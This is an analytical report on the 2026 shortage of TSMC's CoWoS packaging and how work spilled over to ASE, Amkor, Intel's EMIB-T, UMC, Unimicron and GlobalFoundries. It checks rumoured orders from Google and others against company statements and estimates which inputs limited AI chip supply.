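That is largely right during a shortage, because an accelerator that Intel packages frees a place in TSMC's queue for another that ASE may help finish. It is less convincing once CoWoS is plentiful. A customer that moves a product from CoWoS to EMIB may also have Intel do the assembly, and SPIL would then lose the on-substrate step and get nothing in return. ASE has an interest in presenting itself as neutral, and Wu didn't announce any EMIB order on the call.

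### Amkor's gains in Korea and plans for Arizona

Amkor is the main packager outside Taiwan to gain from the shortage. Its revenue rose 26% in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.9 billion. Revenue from computing chips rose 20% from the previous quarter to a record, and Amkor expected a further rise of nearly 30% in the third quarter, according to Statementdog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of its results call. Phones and other communications products were still Amkor's largest business.

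Much of the growth comes from a new data-centre CPU that Amkor began producing in volume in the second quarter. It uses Amkor's high-density fan-out method (HDFO), which connects chips through polymer wiring, as ASE's FOCoS does. Amkor expected output to keep rising through the second half. It didn't name the customer. AMD is a reasonable guess because 华尔街见闻 lists Amkor among the packagers of AMD's Venice, but other companies also need advanced packages for their server CPUs.

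Amkor expected to have four HDFO products and four 2.5D products in volume production during 2026, with this CPU the largest. Its silicon-bridge method won't reach large volumes until after 2028. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators use CoWoS-L, which depends on bridges, so Amkor is unlikely to take over their whole packaging process soon. It can, however, attach the packages to their substrates once TSMC has joined the chips.

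Amkor is moving the assembly of small multi-chip modules, mainly for phones, from Korea to Vietnam to make room for computing chips. The move is one reason why it expected revenue from communications, its largest business, to fall in the third quarter, when it usually rises. Some effects will last into the first half of 2027. In Korea, Amkor is also constructing a building at Songdo, due for completion at the end of 2026, and expanding at Gwangju for data-centre work from 2028. It is adding cleanroom space and installing equipment in Taiwan, but chief executive Kevin Engel gave no capacity figure or completion date.

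Amkor's Arizona campus will come into use later. Engel described the ten-year agreement with TSMC as a framework for expanding packaging and testing in the United States, near TSMC's wafer factory. He said the first phase of the campus was "fully committed", meaning that customers had reserved all of its planned capacity. Amkor still expects the plant to run well below capacity at first and to reduce the company's profit margins in 2027 and 2028. Both can be true because customers can reserve a line years before they have chips to put on it.

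It is debatable how much of the Arizona work is overflow, because TSMC and its customers would want American-made chips packaged nearby instead of in Taiwan even if TSMC's Taiwanese plants had room. By contrast, Wu said ASE would perfect its automated production lines in Taiwan before moving any abroad, although it has two factories in California for testing and development and is preparing a third and a fourth.

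Amkor also has an agreement with Nvidia, lasting five to ten years, under which Nvidia will pay $1.5 billion in advance. Amkor expects the money in 2027 and will record it as revenue only as it does the work, so none of it is in Amkor's 2026 sales. The prepayment is among the best evidence that the overflow will last, because Nvidia is putting cash into a packager other than TSMC. It is also large compared with Amkor's 2026 capital budget of $2.5–3 billion. Only 30–35% of that budget, or $750 million to $1.05 billion, was for HDFO, testing and other advanced packaging capacity, while most of the rest was for buildings.

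### UMC's interposers, and testing

UMC's part in the overflow is much harder to establish. Its known role in 2.5D packaging is to make silicon interposers for OSATs. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that equipment suppliers count UMC, along with ASE and Amkor, among the companies expanding CoWoS capacity. In September 2026 AsiaAI.FYI, summarising TechNews, also named UMC as a beneficiary but gave no customer, volume or contract.

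This suggests that UMC is preparing for more business but does not confirm an order. For a foundry, "CoWoS capacity" most likely means interposer wafers. Another company still has to attach the chips and mount them on a substrate, so adding UMC's wafers to the ASE or Amkor wafers they become would count the same capacity twice.

UMC may also be expanding its silicon interposer capacity just as interposers become less important, since ASE, SPIL and Amkor are putting their new capacity into packages that don't need a full one. UMC could make silicon bridges instead, but it would sell far fewer wafers for the same number of packages.

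The shortage has also reached testing. In *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, Chen (2026) reported in July that orders were moving to outside foundries, packagers and test companies. ASE's spending supports this. In the second quarter it spent $804 million on test equipment, almost as much as the $840 million it spent on packaging. The testing firm KYEC had also announced plans for an American operation, according to Chan's question on the ASE call. That plan alone is weak evidence of overflow, because it gives little indication of what KYEC earned from AI chips in 2026.

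### Unimicron's place in Intel's plans

Unimicron can sell more substrates whether TSMC or SPIL does the assembly, because every CoWoS package needs one. It has a larger role in EMIB-T packages, because the bridges are in the substrate.

Unimicron has secured customer commitments for EMIB-T and is working with two Japanese suppliers to reach mass production in 2027, according to an Economic Daily News report that TrendForce relayed in August. The 2027 date fits Intel's schedule for its first large EMIB-T product. The report doesn't name the customers, and the commitments may range from development agreements to firm orders.

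Unimicron is also expanding its capacity for ABF substrates, which sit under large processors and are named after the insulating film between their copper layers. It can sell them for ordinary GPUs and custom AI chips as well as for EMIB-T. This makes the investment safer, but it also means outsiders can't use the expansion to gauge Intel's orders.

### Revenue in 2026 and plans for later

ASE's on-substrate work and testing, its smaller business in complete packages, and Amkor's CPU programme all contribute to 2026 revenue. ASE's panel line, Amkor's Arizona plant and Unimicron's mass production of EMIB-T substrates come later. The amounts in the table aren't all overflow, and neither ASE nor Amkor distinguishes between work that TSMC had no room for and work the supplier would have won anyway.

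| Firm | Form of overflow | Evidence | Amount | When capacity is ready | In 2026 revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE and SPIL | On-substrate step and testing, partly subcontracted by TSMC | Company results call | Up to about $3.4 billion in 2026, on the July forecast | Already in use; expansion continues | Yes |
| ASE and SPIL | Complete packaging for chip designers | Company results call | About $300 million in 2026 | In use; more capacity in 2027 | Yes |
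| ASE | Packaging on 310 mm panels | Company plan | No figure | First quarter of 2027 | No |
| Amkor, Korea and Taiwan | Data-centre CPU and other advanced packages | Company results call | Computing revenue up 20% in the second quarter; nearly 30% more forecast for the third | CPU in production; Songdo building due at end of 2026; Gwangju from 2028 | Yes |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging and testing under the TSMC agreement | Announced ten-year agreement | First phase fully committed; no value given | Low initial use expected in 2027–2028 | No |
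| Amkor | Packaging and testing for Nvidia | Announced agreement | $1.5 billion prepayment, expected in 2027 | Over five to ten years | Not the prepayment |
| UMC | Probably silicon interposers | Equipment suppliers and press | No figure | No date | Unconfirmed |
| Unimicron | EMIB-T substrates | Press report | No figure | Mass production planned for 2027 | Not from mass production |

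## Unconfirmed order reports and trade statistics

Journalists relied on unnamed sources for several of the largest orders they linked to Intel in 2026. The biggest is from Google, which will reportedly have Intel package its next tensor processing unit (TPU), codenamed HumuFish, with EMIB-T. This would be Google's first move to another packaging method in years. It has used CoWoS since the third generation of TPUs and CoWoS-L for the seventh and eighth, according to TechNews' *Google TPU 傳放棄台積電 CoWoS 轉向英特爾 EMIB-T，以分散風險與降低成本* (2026) ("Google's TPU said to drop TSMC's CoWoS for Intel's EMIB-T to spread risk and cut costs").

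### Three million TPUs

华尔街见闻 ran a headline on 2 June about EMIB-T entering the TPU supply chain, and another on 8 June about a report that Google planned to order three million AI chips from Intel. On 10 June, James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, described it as a packaging order for 2028. TrendForce had predicted in 2025 that cloud companies would make this kind of move.

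Intel's shares rose more than 13% before the market opened, but 张 reported that Wall Street analysts disagreed about whether Google was buying wafers from Intel or only packaging services. At an illustrative price of $1,000 per package, packaging three million TPUs would bring Intel $3 billion in revenue. If Intel also made the processors, its revenue would be much higher and TSMC would lose that business.

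On 15 June, *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026) relayed reports that Google also planned to have Samsung make some TPU wafers. Within one week, the press had named both of TSMC's main rivals as possible wafer suppliers for Google.

On 1 July the research firm SemiAnalysis stated flatly on X that HumuFish would use EMIB-T instead of CoWoS, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* ("SemiAnalysis: Google's next TPU will use Intel's EMIB-T packaging"). It attributed the choice mostly to design and cost, with a second supplier as a further benefit. If that is right, not all of the order should be counted as overflow.

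Later articles added little independent evidence. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) still called Google's choice "reported" on 15 July, and TechNews's article the next day appears to retell Shilov's.

### What MediaTek has confirmed

MediaTek, which designs accelerators for what it calls a major US cloud company, has come closest to confirming the order. In prepared remarks for its results call on 31 July, MediaTek (2026) said production of its first accelerator would begin in the fourth quarter. It said the second was on track for high-volume production in 2028, with help from an "advanced packaging partner". It was also using both CoWoS and EMIB-T to develop very large chips, it said.

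MediaTek named neither Google nor Intel in its prepared remarks. But it also said on the call that the Intel EMIB process for its second accelerator had reached a very good yield, according to *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026). Intel is therefore due to package that accelerator. Who makes the wafers is unconfirmed, but TSMC is the most likely supplier because MediaTek emphasised its close work with TSMC and its experience with 2-nanometre designs.

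The customer is very probably Google. MediaTek did not name the customer, as the Taipei Times (2026) noted, but according to reports the chip was a TPU. Eight days before the call, the broker KGI's *2Q26 results preview* (2026) listed two Google projects at MediaTek: Zebrafish, an eighth-generation TPU due from the fourth quarter of 2026, and HumuFish, a ninth-generation one due from the fourth quarter of 2027. Zebrafish's date matches the date for MediaTek's first accelerator. None of this supports the figure of three million, which does not appear in MediaTek's remarks.

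MediaTek expects more than $2 billion of data-centre revenue in 2026, but this isn't evidence that work is moving to Intel. MediaTek's second accelerator won't be in production that year, and if the first is Zebrafish, it probably uses TSMC's CoWoS-L, like other eighth-generation TPUs.

The press soon made MediaTek's partial confirmation sound complete. On 5 August, 新浪财经 claimed in the headline of *Wedbush：联发科EMIB良率评论“完全证实”谷歌TPU* (2026) that MediaTek's comment on yields "fully confirms" Google's TPU. In the article, the analyst from the investment firm Wedbush says only that the comment further supports Intel's progress and may mean that a TPU order is close.

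Three weeks later, Liu (2026) wrote in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* that Google's TPU "was confirmed" to use EMIB, but did not say who had confirmed it. The Chinese version, DIGITIMES's *Google、聯發科擁抱「先進封裝多元化」 英特爾、台積電再交鋒* (2026) ("Google and MediaTek embrace packaging diversification as Intel and TSMC clash again"), begins with what Taiwanese suppliers were saying in private. Its word for "confirmed", 確定, can also mean just "settled". Microsoft was the first company to announce publicly that it would use EMIB for its own chips, in November, but an English reader could easily have concluded from Liu's article that Google had announced its order.

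### Rumours of delay, and the way back to CoWoS

By late October, the rumours were about problems with EMIB yields and a delay. MediaTek's shares fell below NT$4,000 on 30 October, more than 30% under their peak, partly because of doubts about packaging yields, according to 三立新聞網's *魏哲家曾盼台積電追上「它」！聯發科法說當日重挫 網笑CC金口成真* (2026) ("Wei once hoped TSMC would catch up with it: MediaTek plunges on the day of its results call"). On that day's call, MediaTek's managers responded to the rumours and said the second accelerator was still due for mass production in the first quarter of 2028, according to Liu's *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (2026).

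KGI's forecast date for HumuFish had been the fourth quarter of 2027. An investor who mistook that forecast for MediaTek's own plan could have seen the first quarter of 2028 as a delay, even though in July MediaTek had already given 2028 as the date.

In early November MediaTek hired Navid Shahriari, a former executive vice-president of Intel with 37 years' experience in semiconductors and packaging. 三立新聞網's *聯發科強攻AI先進封裝！重金挖角英特爾退休老將 出任資深副總* ("MediaTek pushes into AI packaging and hires a retired Intel veteran as senior vice-president") presents this partly as an effort to overcome yield problems. The hire shows that MediaTek takes advanced packaging seriously, but the company would have reason to make it whether EMIB-T was going well or badly.

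If Intel falls behind schedule, Google's fallback is still CoWoS, according to the SemiAnalysis posts that 龙 described. SemiAnalysis did not report that Google had already returned to CoWoS. Switching would be slow because MediaTek would have to adapt a chip designed for EMIB and then secure capacity at TSMC. By September some customers were waiting more than a year for CoWoS, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS供应紧缺使得客户聚焦英特尔EMIB-T* (2026) ("CoWoS shortage said to turn customers towards Intel's EMIB-T"). So for mass production in early 2028, Google or MediaTek would have to reserve CoWoS capacity by about the end of 2026.

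MediaTek's October statement is moderately good evidence that no such switch had happened, because changing the package at that stage would probably have delayed the product, and MediaTek kept to its date.

It is less clear whether HumuFish is the nine-reticle product that Intel began making in December. Intel plans to ramp up that product in 2027, which is slightly early for a chip due in the first quarter of 2028. The product may be for another company, or Intel may plan to stockpile packages in late 2027 for MediaTek's first large deliveries.

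### Nvidia, Amazon and Meta

The evidence for the other big companies is much weaker. In its July article on Wei's comments, TrendForce repeated a list of potential EMIB customers from the technology site Wccftech. The list included HumuFish, Nvidia's Feynman and Amazon's Trainium 3, but TrendForce gave no volumes, dates or wafer suppliers.

Nvidia has scheduled Feynman for 2028, so it could reasonably have been choosing a packager in 2026. One of the June headlines in 华尔街见闻 also mentioned Nvidia testing Intel's 18A process, but that concerns wafers, and a company can test a process without ordering anything. In September 东方财富网 reported only that Nvidia was strongly interested in EMIB-T. Nvidia had made much firmer commitments elsewhere, booking more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027 and agreeing to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance. A company that buys so much packaging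 has good reason to try every alternative, so Nvidia's interest is weak evidence of an order.

The Trainium 3 report is also doubtful because moving the chip to EMIB in 2026 would have meant redesigning the package of a product already on sale. Amazon launched Trainium 3, which TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre process, in December 2025. A later Trainium would be a more plausible candidate, and outlets may have garbled the name as they repeated the story.

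In September Chen reported that Annapurna, Amazon's chip division, had gained more 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC after sending more AI chip designs for manufacture, so TSMC was clearly keeping Amazon's wafer business. However, Morgan Stanley estimated in July that Amazon's demand for CoWoS-type packaging would grow by 43% in 2027, less than that of any other big accelerator customer. Amazon might be planning to have some chips packaged another way, or Morgan Stanley might just expect it to sell fewer chips. Intel has named Amazon Web Services as a foundry customer, but it has not linked that business to Trainium.

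The September report by 东方财富网, taken from another Chinese outlet, 科创板日报, says that Meta and Broadcom were considering a move from CoWoS to EMIB to cut costs. A move to save money would not strictly be overflow. The report gives no product or date. TSMC made the processors for Meta's earlier accelerators and would keep that business if Meta changed only the packager.

Morgan Stanley estimates that only Nvidia needs more CoWoS wafers than Broadcom, so Broadcom's interest could matter more than Meta's, although a company can consider a move without spending anything on it.

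### The report about Intel's Malaysian plants

The orders described so far were mostly for 2027 and later. In August 2026 the Economic Daily News, citing unnamed sources, reported that some advanced packaging orders were already going to Intel's Malaysian plants, to help large customers that TSMC and Intel shared. TrendForce relayed the report on 19 August. 电子产品世界's *英特尔 EMIB‑T 技术推进势头强劲，台积电 CoWoS 产能紧张催生订单外溢* (2026) ("Intel's EMIB-T gathers pace as tight CoWoS capacity sends orders elsewhere") repeated it almost point for point in Chinese the same afternoon. Neither article adds evidence to the newspaper's report.

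TrendForce also reported that analysts had inferred from trade data that Intel was packaging chips with HBM in Malaysia for TSMC's customers. About $1.3 billion of HBM had reportedly gone to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan had fallen below $3 billion. The analysts believed that Intel was the only company in Malaysia able to package HBM on a large scale.

The inference is reasonable in singling out Intel. ASE and Amkor also have plants in Malaysia, but ASE was keeping its new automated lines in Taiwan for the time being, and Amkor's announced expansions for AI chips are elsewhere. The inference is weaker on the quantity of HBM and on the figures themselves.

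TrendForce doesn't say which period the numbers cover or which customs office they come from. The phrase "shipments to" suggests a third country's exports, most likely South Korea's, because Samsung and SK hynix make their HBM there. The period is probably a month. Suppose TSMC processes 100,000 CoWoS wafers in a month, each wafer yields 10 to 17 packages, and each package holds eight HBM stacks at $500 each. TSMC's customers would then need between $4 billion and $6.8 billion of HBM. Some CoWoS products contain no HBM, and some HBM comes from Micron's factories outside Korea, so a figure just under $3 billion is believable for a month of Korean exports but far too low for a quarter.

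At $500 a stack, $1.3 billion buys 2.6 million stacks, enough for 325,000 packages with eight stacks each, or about 217,000 with the 12 stacks that Intel's 120 mm package can hold. Even at $1,000 a stack, it would supply more than 100,000 large accelerators. If Intel had been assembling that many every month by August, it is unlikely to have announced in December that it was making the first batches for its first EMIB-T customer.

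The fall in shipments to Taiwan also fits the theory poorly. TSMC's own lines were full and expanding, so Taiwan should have needed at least as much HBM as before, and the HBM sent to Malaysia should have been additional. Normal monthly variation in deliveries, a shortage of HBM at memory makers, or TSMC's customers using up stock would better explain the fall.

### Other explanations for the memory

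Test packages would account for little of the $1.3 billion. James had reported in June that SK hynix was testing its HBM with EMIB. Intel supplied roughly 20 test chips in 2026. If 20 designs each took 1,000 packages, with 12 stacks per package at $500 a stack, they would use $120 million of HBM, less than a tenth of the total. Real test runs are often smaller, and some use dummy memory.

A customer could instead have been stockpiling HBM in Penang for a product due in 2027. At 5% annual interest, holding $1.3 billion of memory for six months would cost about $33 million, which would not be much of an obstacle. The greater drawback is that memory stored in Penang can't go into accelerators that would sell immediately. A buyer who feared a worse shortage in 2027 might still accept that, and stockpiling fits Intel's December schedule much better than volume production in August does.

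The figures may also reflect shipments between a memory maker's own factories, which count as trade when the factories are in different countries. Micron, for example, has assembly and test plants in Malaysia. But Micron doesn't make its memory chips in Korea, so this explanation works only if the figures come from another country or from Malaysia's own import records.

Some of the memory reported as HBM may also be other types. The six-digit customs code that most countries share for memory chips, 8542.32, doesn't separate HBM from the rest. Analysts often estimate Korea's HBM exports from a category for multi-chip memory packages, which also includes memory for phones, and factories in Malaysia assemble many electronics that use ordinary memory. Memory was also expensive in 2026 (in July, Wei joked about being "jealous" of memory companies' 86% gross margins), so the dollar value of shipments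 to Malaysia could have risen sharply without many more chips arriving.

Finally, traders may have sent the memory on to another country. Malaysia is a regional distribution centre, and US restrictions on selling HBM to China, in force since December 2024, give some buyers a motive to route it through a third country. TrendForce's account contains no evidence of this.

Later customs data could separate these explanations:

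| Explanation | What trade data should show afterwards |
|---|---|
| Intel is packaging accelerators in volume | HBM keeps arriving, and Malaysia's processor exports soon rise by more than the value of the HBM |
| A customer is stockpiling | HBM arrives for some months, with no matching rise in exports until 2027 |
| The memory is being re-exported | Malaysia's own memory exports rise by a similar amount within weeks |
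| The category includes ordinary memory | Shipments follow memory prices and the output of phones, servers and storage devices |

On the evidence available by December, stockpiling and ordinary memory are the most plausible explanations for most of the $1.3 billion. Intel may well have been doing some packaging in Malaysia for TSMC's customers, since a new plant in Penang began initial operation during the year, but the HBM figures are a poor guide to how much packaging it did.

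### GlobalFoundries and the interposers

On 9 October the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 linked GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, to CoWoS in *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) ("TSMC's third-quarter revenue sets another record, and CoWoS finds another helper"). GlobalFoundries had itself announced its agreement with TSMC the day before, according to 钛媒体's *格芯与台积电达成20亿美元协议，将在美国生产先进封装硅中介层* ("GlobalFoundries and TSMC reach $2 billion agreement to make silicon interposers in the US").

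GlobalFoundries said it will make silicon interposers for CoWoS at its factory in Malta, New York, in a statement reproduced in Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers*. The $2 billion agreement has an initial term of five years and also covers components with deep trench capacitors. GlobalFoundries expects volume production to start ramping up in the first half of 2028, so the agreement could not help customers in 2026.

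This is subcontracting, because GlobalFoundries will provide a manufacturing service to TSMC, but it covers only one component and none of the assembly.

The statement does not give the number of wafers. If TSMC paid $2,000 for each interposer wafer, $400 million a year would buy 200,000, or nearly 17,000 a month. At $4,000 each, it would buy about 8,000 a month. Either amount would exceed UMC's planned capacity. 董 reports in *台积电20亿美元硅中介层大单交给格罗方德，CoWoS关键组件首次转由美国生产* ("TSMC gives GlobalFoundries a $2 billion interposer order, moving a key CoWoS component to US production for the first time") that UMC is doubling its interposer output from 3,000 to 6,000 wafers a month. That expansion makes UMC's part in the overflow a little clearer, though 董 does not name UMC's customers.

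The analyst 陸行之 said this was the first time TSMC had given a key component to a competitor, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電釋單格芯 分析師點CoPoS成觀察重點* ("TSMC gives work to GlobalFoundries, and an analyst points to CoPoS"). He thought TSMC wanted supply within the United States, relief from a bottleneck, and less investment risk when packaging technology changes. The last motive is persuasive because TSMC's planned move to CoPoS panels could soon take work away from any new interposer line it built for round wafers. GlobalFoundries will now carry some of that risk, although a five-year agreement commits TSMC to using interposers into the next decade.

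### Rumour and record

By early December company statements had confirmed parts of these stories, but seldom the most striking parts.

| Report | When it appeared | Original basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's HumuFish will use EMIB-T | June–July | Unnamed sources, then SemiAnalysis | Largely supported: MediaTek says its second accelerator uses EMIB, but has not named Google |
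| Intel will package three million TPUs in 2028 | June | Unnamed sources | Volume unconfirmed |
| Nvidia's Feynman may use EMIB | July | Wccftech, through TrendForce | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon's Trainium 3 may use EMIB | July | Wccftech, through TrendForce | Unconfirmed, and unlikely for a chip already on sale |
| Intel's Malaysian plants are taking overflow | August | Unnamed sources and HBM trade figures | Some work plausible; large volumes in August unlikely |
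| Meta and Broadcom are considering EMIB | September | Unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
| GlobalFoundries will make CoWoS interposers | October | Company announcement | Confirmed, with production from 2028 |

The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against most of these reports. Chip designers don't usually announce who packages their chips, and Feynman and HumuFish are products for 2027 or 2028, so neither company had much reason to comment in 2026. But the Malaysian report described work that was supposedly under way. Intel's talk of first batches four months later is therefore real evidence against the larger version of that report.

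Microsoft was the first to announce an agreement, but it was on neither Wccftech's July list nor 东方财富网's September list of interested companies. The reporters may have relied mainly on Taiwanese suppliers, who would know more about MediaTek's plans than about Microsoft's. Those suppliers also stand to gain if investors expect large EMIB orders.

The reports were more reliable about where work was moving than about how much of it was moving. A supplier can see that a customer has asked for EMIB samples or a new substrate, but can much less easily tell whether the customer will buy 300,000 packages or three million. Intel's share price jumped 13% in June, before analysts had agreed on what Google was reportedly buying.

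## How much the overflow adds to AI chip supply

Packaging by ASE or Intel adds to the supply of AI chips only if there are also enough processors, memory and substrates. Each accelerator needs a fixed amount of all three, plus time on a tester, so the scarcest input limits how many the industry can finish.

Suppose in one month there are enough advanced wafers for 110 accelerators, enough HBM for 105 and enough packaging for 90. The industry can finish only 90. If outside packagers add capacity for 20 more, output rises by only 15, to 105, because there is no HBM for the other five. More packaging would then add nothing until memory makers produced more HBM, and even then the wafer supply would limit output to 110.

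A packager's capacity is therefore only an upper limit on how much it adds to AI chip supply. The actual gain depends on how much scarcer packaging is than the next scarcest input.

### Which input was scarcest in late 2026

C.C. Wei's remarks on TSMC's July call suggest that packaging limited AI chip supply more than wafers did, though perhaps not by much, since he also called the gap in wafers at 3 nanometres (nm) and below "very big". He started to compare that gap with something else, then stopped and said he didn't want to comment on memory.

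The few available estimates imply a larger shortage of wafers than of packaging. Robert Sanders assumed on the call that demand for these wafers was 30 to 50% above supply, which would mean TSMC could meet only 67 to 77% of it. Supply-chain sources put the packaging shortfall at about 20% in July, narrowing to 10% by the end of the year. If both estimates were right and TSMC shared out its wafers evenly, extra packaging would add no accelerators.

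But TSMC doesn't have to divide the wafers evenly among types of chip. Sanders's range covers phone and PC processors as well as AI chips, and Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. In the second quarter, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% while its smartphone revenue fell 4%. The wafer shortage for accelerators could therefore be smaller than the overall figure implies.

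By a rough calculation, one 3 nm wafer can supply two CoWoS wafers. A 3 nm wafer holds about 60 processors of the largest size, and yields 40 if two-thirds work. A CoWoS wafer holds about ten packages of 5.5 reticles, each with two processors, so it uses 20. Even if every accelerator used 3 nm processors, 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month would need only 62,500 of the 165,000 3 nm wafers that Zeng gives as TSMC's monthly target. Another 35,000 CoWoS-type wafers at outside packagers would need 17,500 more, or about 11% of the target. TSMC could supply those 3 nm wafers, but only by making phone and PC companies wait.

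Wafers are harder to get elsewhere than packaging. TrendForce explained in April that AI chips were moving from 4 nm to 3 nm before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved on to 2 nm, so both needed the same production lines. Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nm, and customers had finalised most designs one to three years earlier. A designer can take a finished TSMC wafer to another packager, but moving the processor to another foundry means redesigning much of it.

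If packaging had lagged far behind wafer production, unfinished processors should have piled up. TSMC's inventory rose by seven days in the second quarter, to 87 days, but the company attributed this mainly to starting up 2 nm production. Inventory fell to 82 days in the third quarter as wafer shipments rose, according to 张. These figures are weak evidence against a large stockpile, because customers may own some of the waiting wafers and TSMC can avoid making processors it has no room to package.

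Memory was probably close to being the limit too. In late August and early September, headlines on AsiaAI.FYI described memory and packaging as threats to Nvidia's growth target and reported that Nvidia was still short of memory after Samsung had committed 70% of its capacity until 2031. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the overall memory shortage to narrow significantly in 2027 as makers expand capacity for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM (Chiang, 2026). That should help, but HBM also has to be stacked and tested, so ordinary DRAM could become plentiful first.

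Prices don't show conclusively which input was scarcest. Memory makers had higher margins than TSMC, but Wei said TSMC deliberately avoided sudden price increases that would harm its customers. A product can be just as scarce when its supplier rations it instead of raising the price.

Substrates could become a more serious limit as packaging expands. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck* (2026), a blog article from June, says three Taiwanese suppliers had sold out of ABF substrates, with orders stretching into 2028 and 2029. According to TrendForce, Nvidia had also moved early to secure T-glass, a glass cloth that strengthens substrates and expands very little when heated. EMIB-T is especially exposed to shortages because its substrates are harder to make. A customer that moves from TSMC to Intel may therefore still have to wait for substrates from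 suppliers such as Unimicron.

Wei said in July that testers were also in short supply. He said the same of power management chips, which regulate the voltage in a server. Even a finished accelerator can be held up by a lack of these cheaper parts, and more packaging would not fix that. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) describes growing pressure on power management and other chips made with older processes.

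Packaging was probably still the scarcest input for many AI chip designers in late 2026, with advanced wafers and HBM nearly as scarce. The overflow could therefore raise AI chip output, but probably by less than the outside packagers' full capacity.

### What arrives when

| When | Addition | Input | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2026 | CoWoS-type lines at ASE, SPIL, Amkor and others | Packaging | About 35,000 wafers a month by year-end | UBS's industry total, less 125,000 for TSMC |
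| First half of 2027 | New 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan | Wafers | No figure | 张 |
| From 2027 | EMIB-T in volume | Packaging | No figure | Intel |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 3 nm production at TSMC's second Arizona factory | Wafers | No figure | 张 |
| End of 2027 | TSMC's CoWoS expansion | Packaging | 170,000–200,000 wafers a month in total | Trade press |
| First half of 2028 | Another 3 nm factory in Tainan | Wafers | No figure | 张 |
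| During 2028 | 3 nm production at TSMC's second factory in Japan | Wafers | No figure | 张 |
| By 2028 | TSMC's CoWoS expansion | Packaging | 260,000 wafers a month in total | AsiaAI.FYI |
| Late 2028 | TSMC's packaging plant in Arizona | Packaging | No figure | TVBS News |

The factory dates are when volume production starts. A wafer then spends about three months or more in a 3 nm factory before it can be packaged, so the first new Tainan plant will add little to accelerator supply before the second half of 2027. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which should provide some wafers sooner. It expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and as phone processors move to 2 nm, more 3 nm lines will be free for AI chips.

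Outside packagers could add the most capacity in 2026 because they already had buildings and some machines. *日月光 $ASX 85 億美元資本支出與 15 座新廠* ("ASE's $8.5 billion capital spending and 15 new plants"), a post by the investor blog unclestocknotes, reports that ASE paid the display maker Innolux about NT$982 million extra to leave a Tainan factory early so that ASE could have the building sooner. A new packaging plant normally takes two to three years to build, according to the post, and one ASE is building in Kaohsiung won't be finished until the second quarter of 2028.

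### How large the additions are

The 35,000 wafers a month of capacity outside TSMC would equal 28% of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026, but far fewer wafers than that can have been used for accelerators. ASE's revenue suggests that it and SPIL carried out the complete packaging process on no more than about 4,000 wafers a month on average, mostly for server CPUs.

DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) ("Server CPUs turn to CoWoS-like packaging, ASE and SPIL capacity to pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027") supports a low figure for ASE. If Amkor still had more capacity in 2026 than ASE and SPIL combined, the two had less than half of the 35,000, or under 17,500, compared with the 20,000–25,000 that equipment makers had forecast for ASE.

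Sending server CPU orders to outside packagers adds few accelerators to the supply, because TSMC was already giving accelerators priority on its CoWoS lines. If TSMC would have turned the CPUs away anyway, packaging them elsewhere frees no CoWoS capacity. The outside packaging does increase the supply of server CPUs, which AI data centres also need.

ASE and Amkor contribute more directly to accelerator supply by handling the on-substrate step. The capacity to mount chips on substrates limits how many finished packages TSMC's chip-on-wafer lines can yield. Without the two subcontractors, some of TSMC's 125,000 wafers would presumably have waited for that step. TSMC's capacity figure already includes their contribution.

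Powertech, Taiwan's second-largest OSAT, may add some complete packaging capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech* cites the Economic Daily News as reporting that Powertech had developed a rival to CoWoS-L and won large orders from several American AI chip companies, but doesn't name the companies.

Intel's contribution is the hardest to estimate. Intel publishes no figure in wafers per month, and such a figure would mean little because EMIB uses no interposer wafers, so the only fair comparison is in finished packages. Google's rumoured order of three million TPUs for 2028 gives an idea of the possible scale. To make the same number, TSMC would need 25,000 CoWoS wafers a month if each wafer held ten 5.5-reticle interposers, or 50,000 if each held five nine-reticle ones. That is 10 to 19% of the capacity that AsiaAI.FYI expects TSMC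 to have in 2028, a substantial addition if the order is real. Google would also need 24 to 36 million HBM stacks, at eight to 12 per package.

Intel's and Amkor's capacity may overlap as well. t.media reports that Intel has outsourced some EMIB production to Amkor's plant at Songdo in South Korea. Any space and staff Amkor uses there for EMIB are unavailable for its own packaging methods.

It is unclear how much of the capacity added in 2027 will come from outside packagers rather than TSMC. UBS expects the industry's capacity to grow by 90,000 wafers a month that year. Outside packagers would supply half of that growth if TSMC goes from 125,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, but only a sixth if TSMC reaches 200,000.

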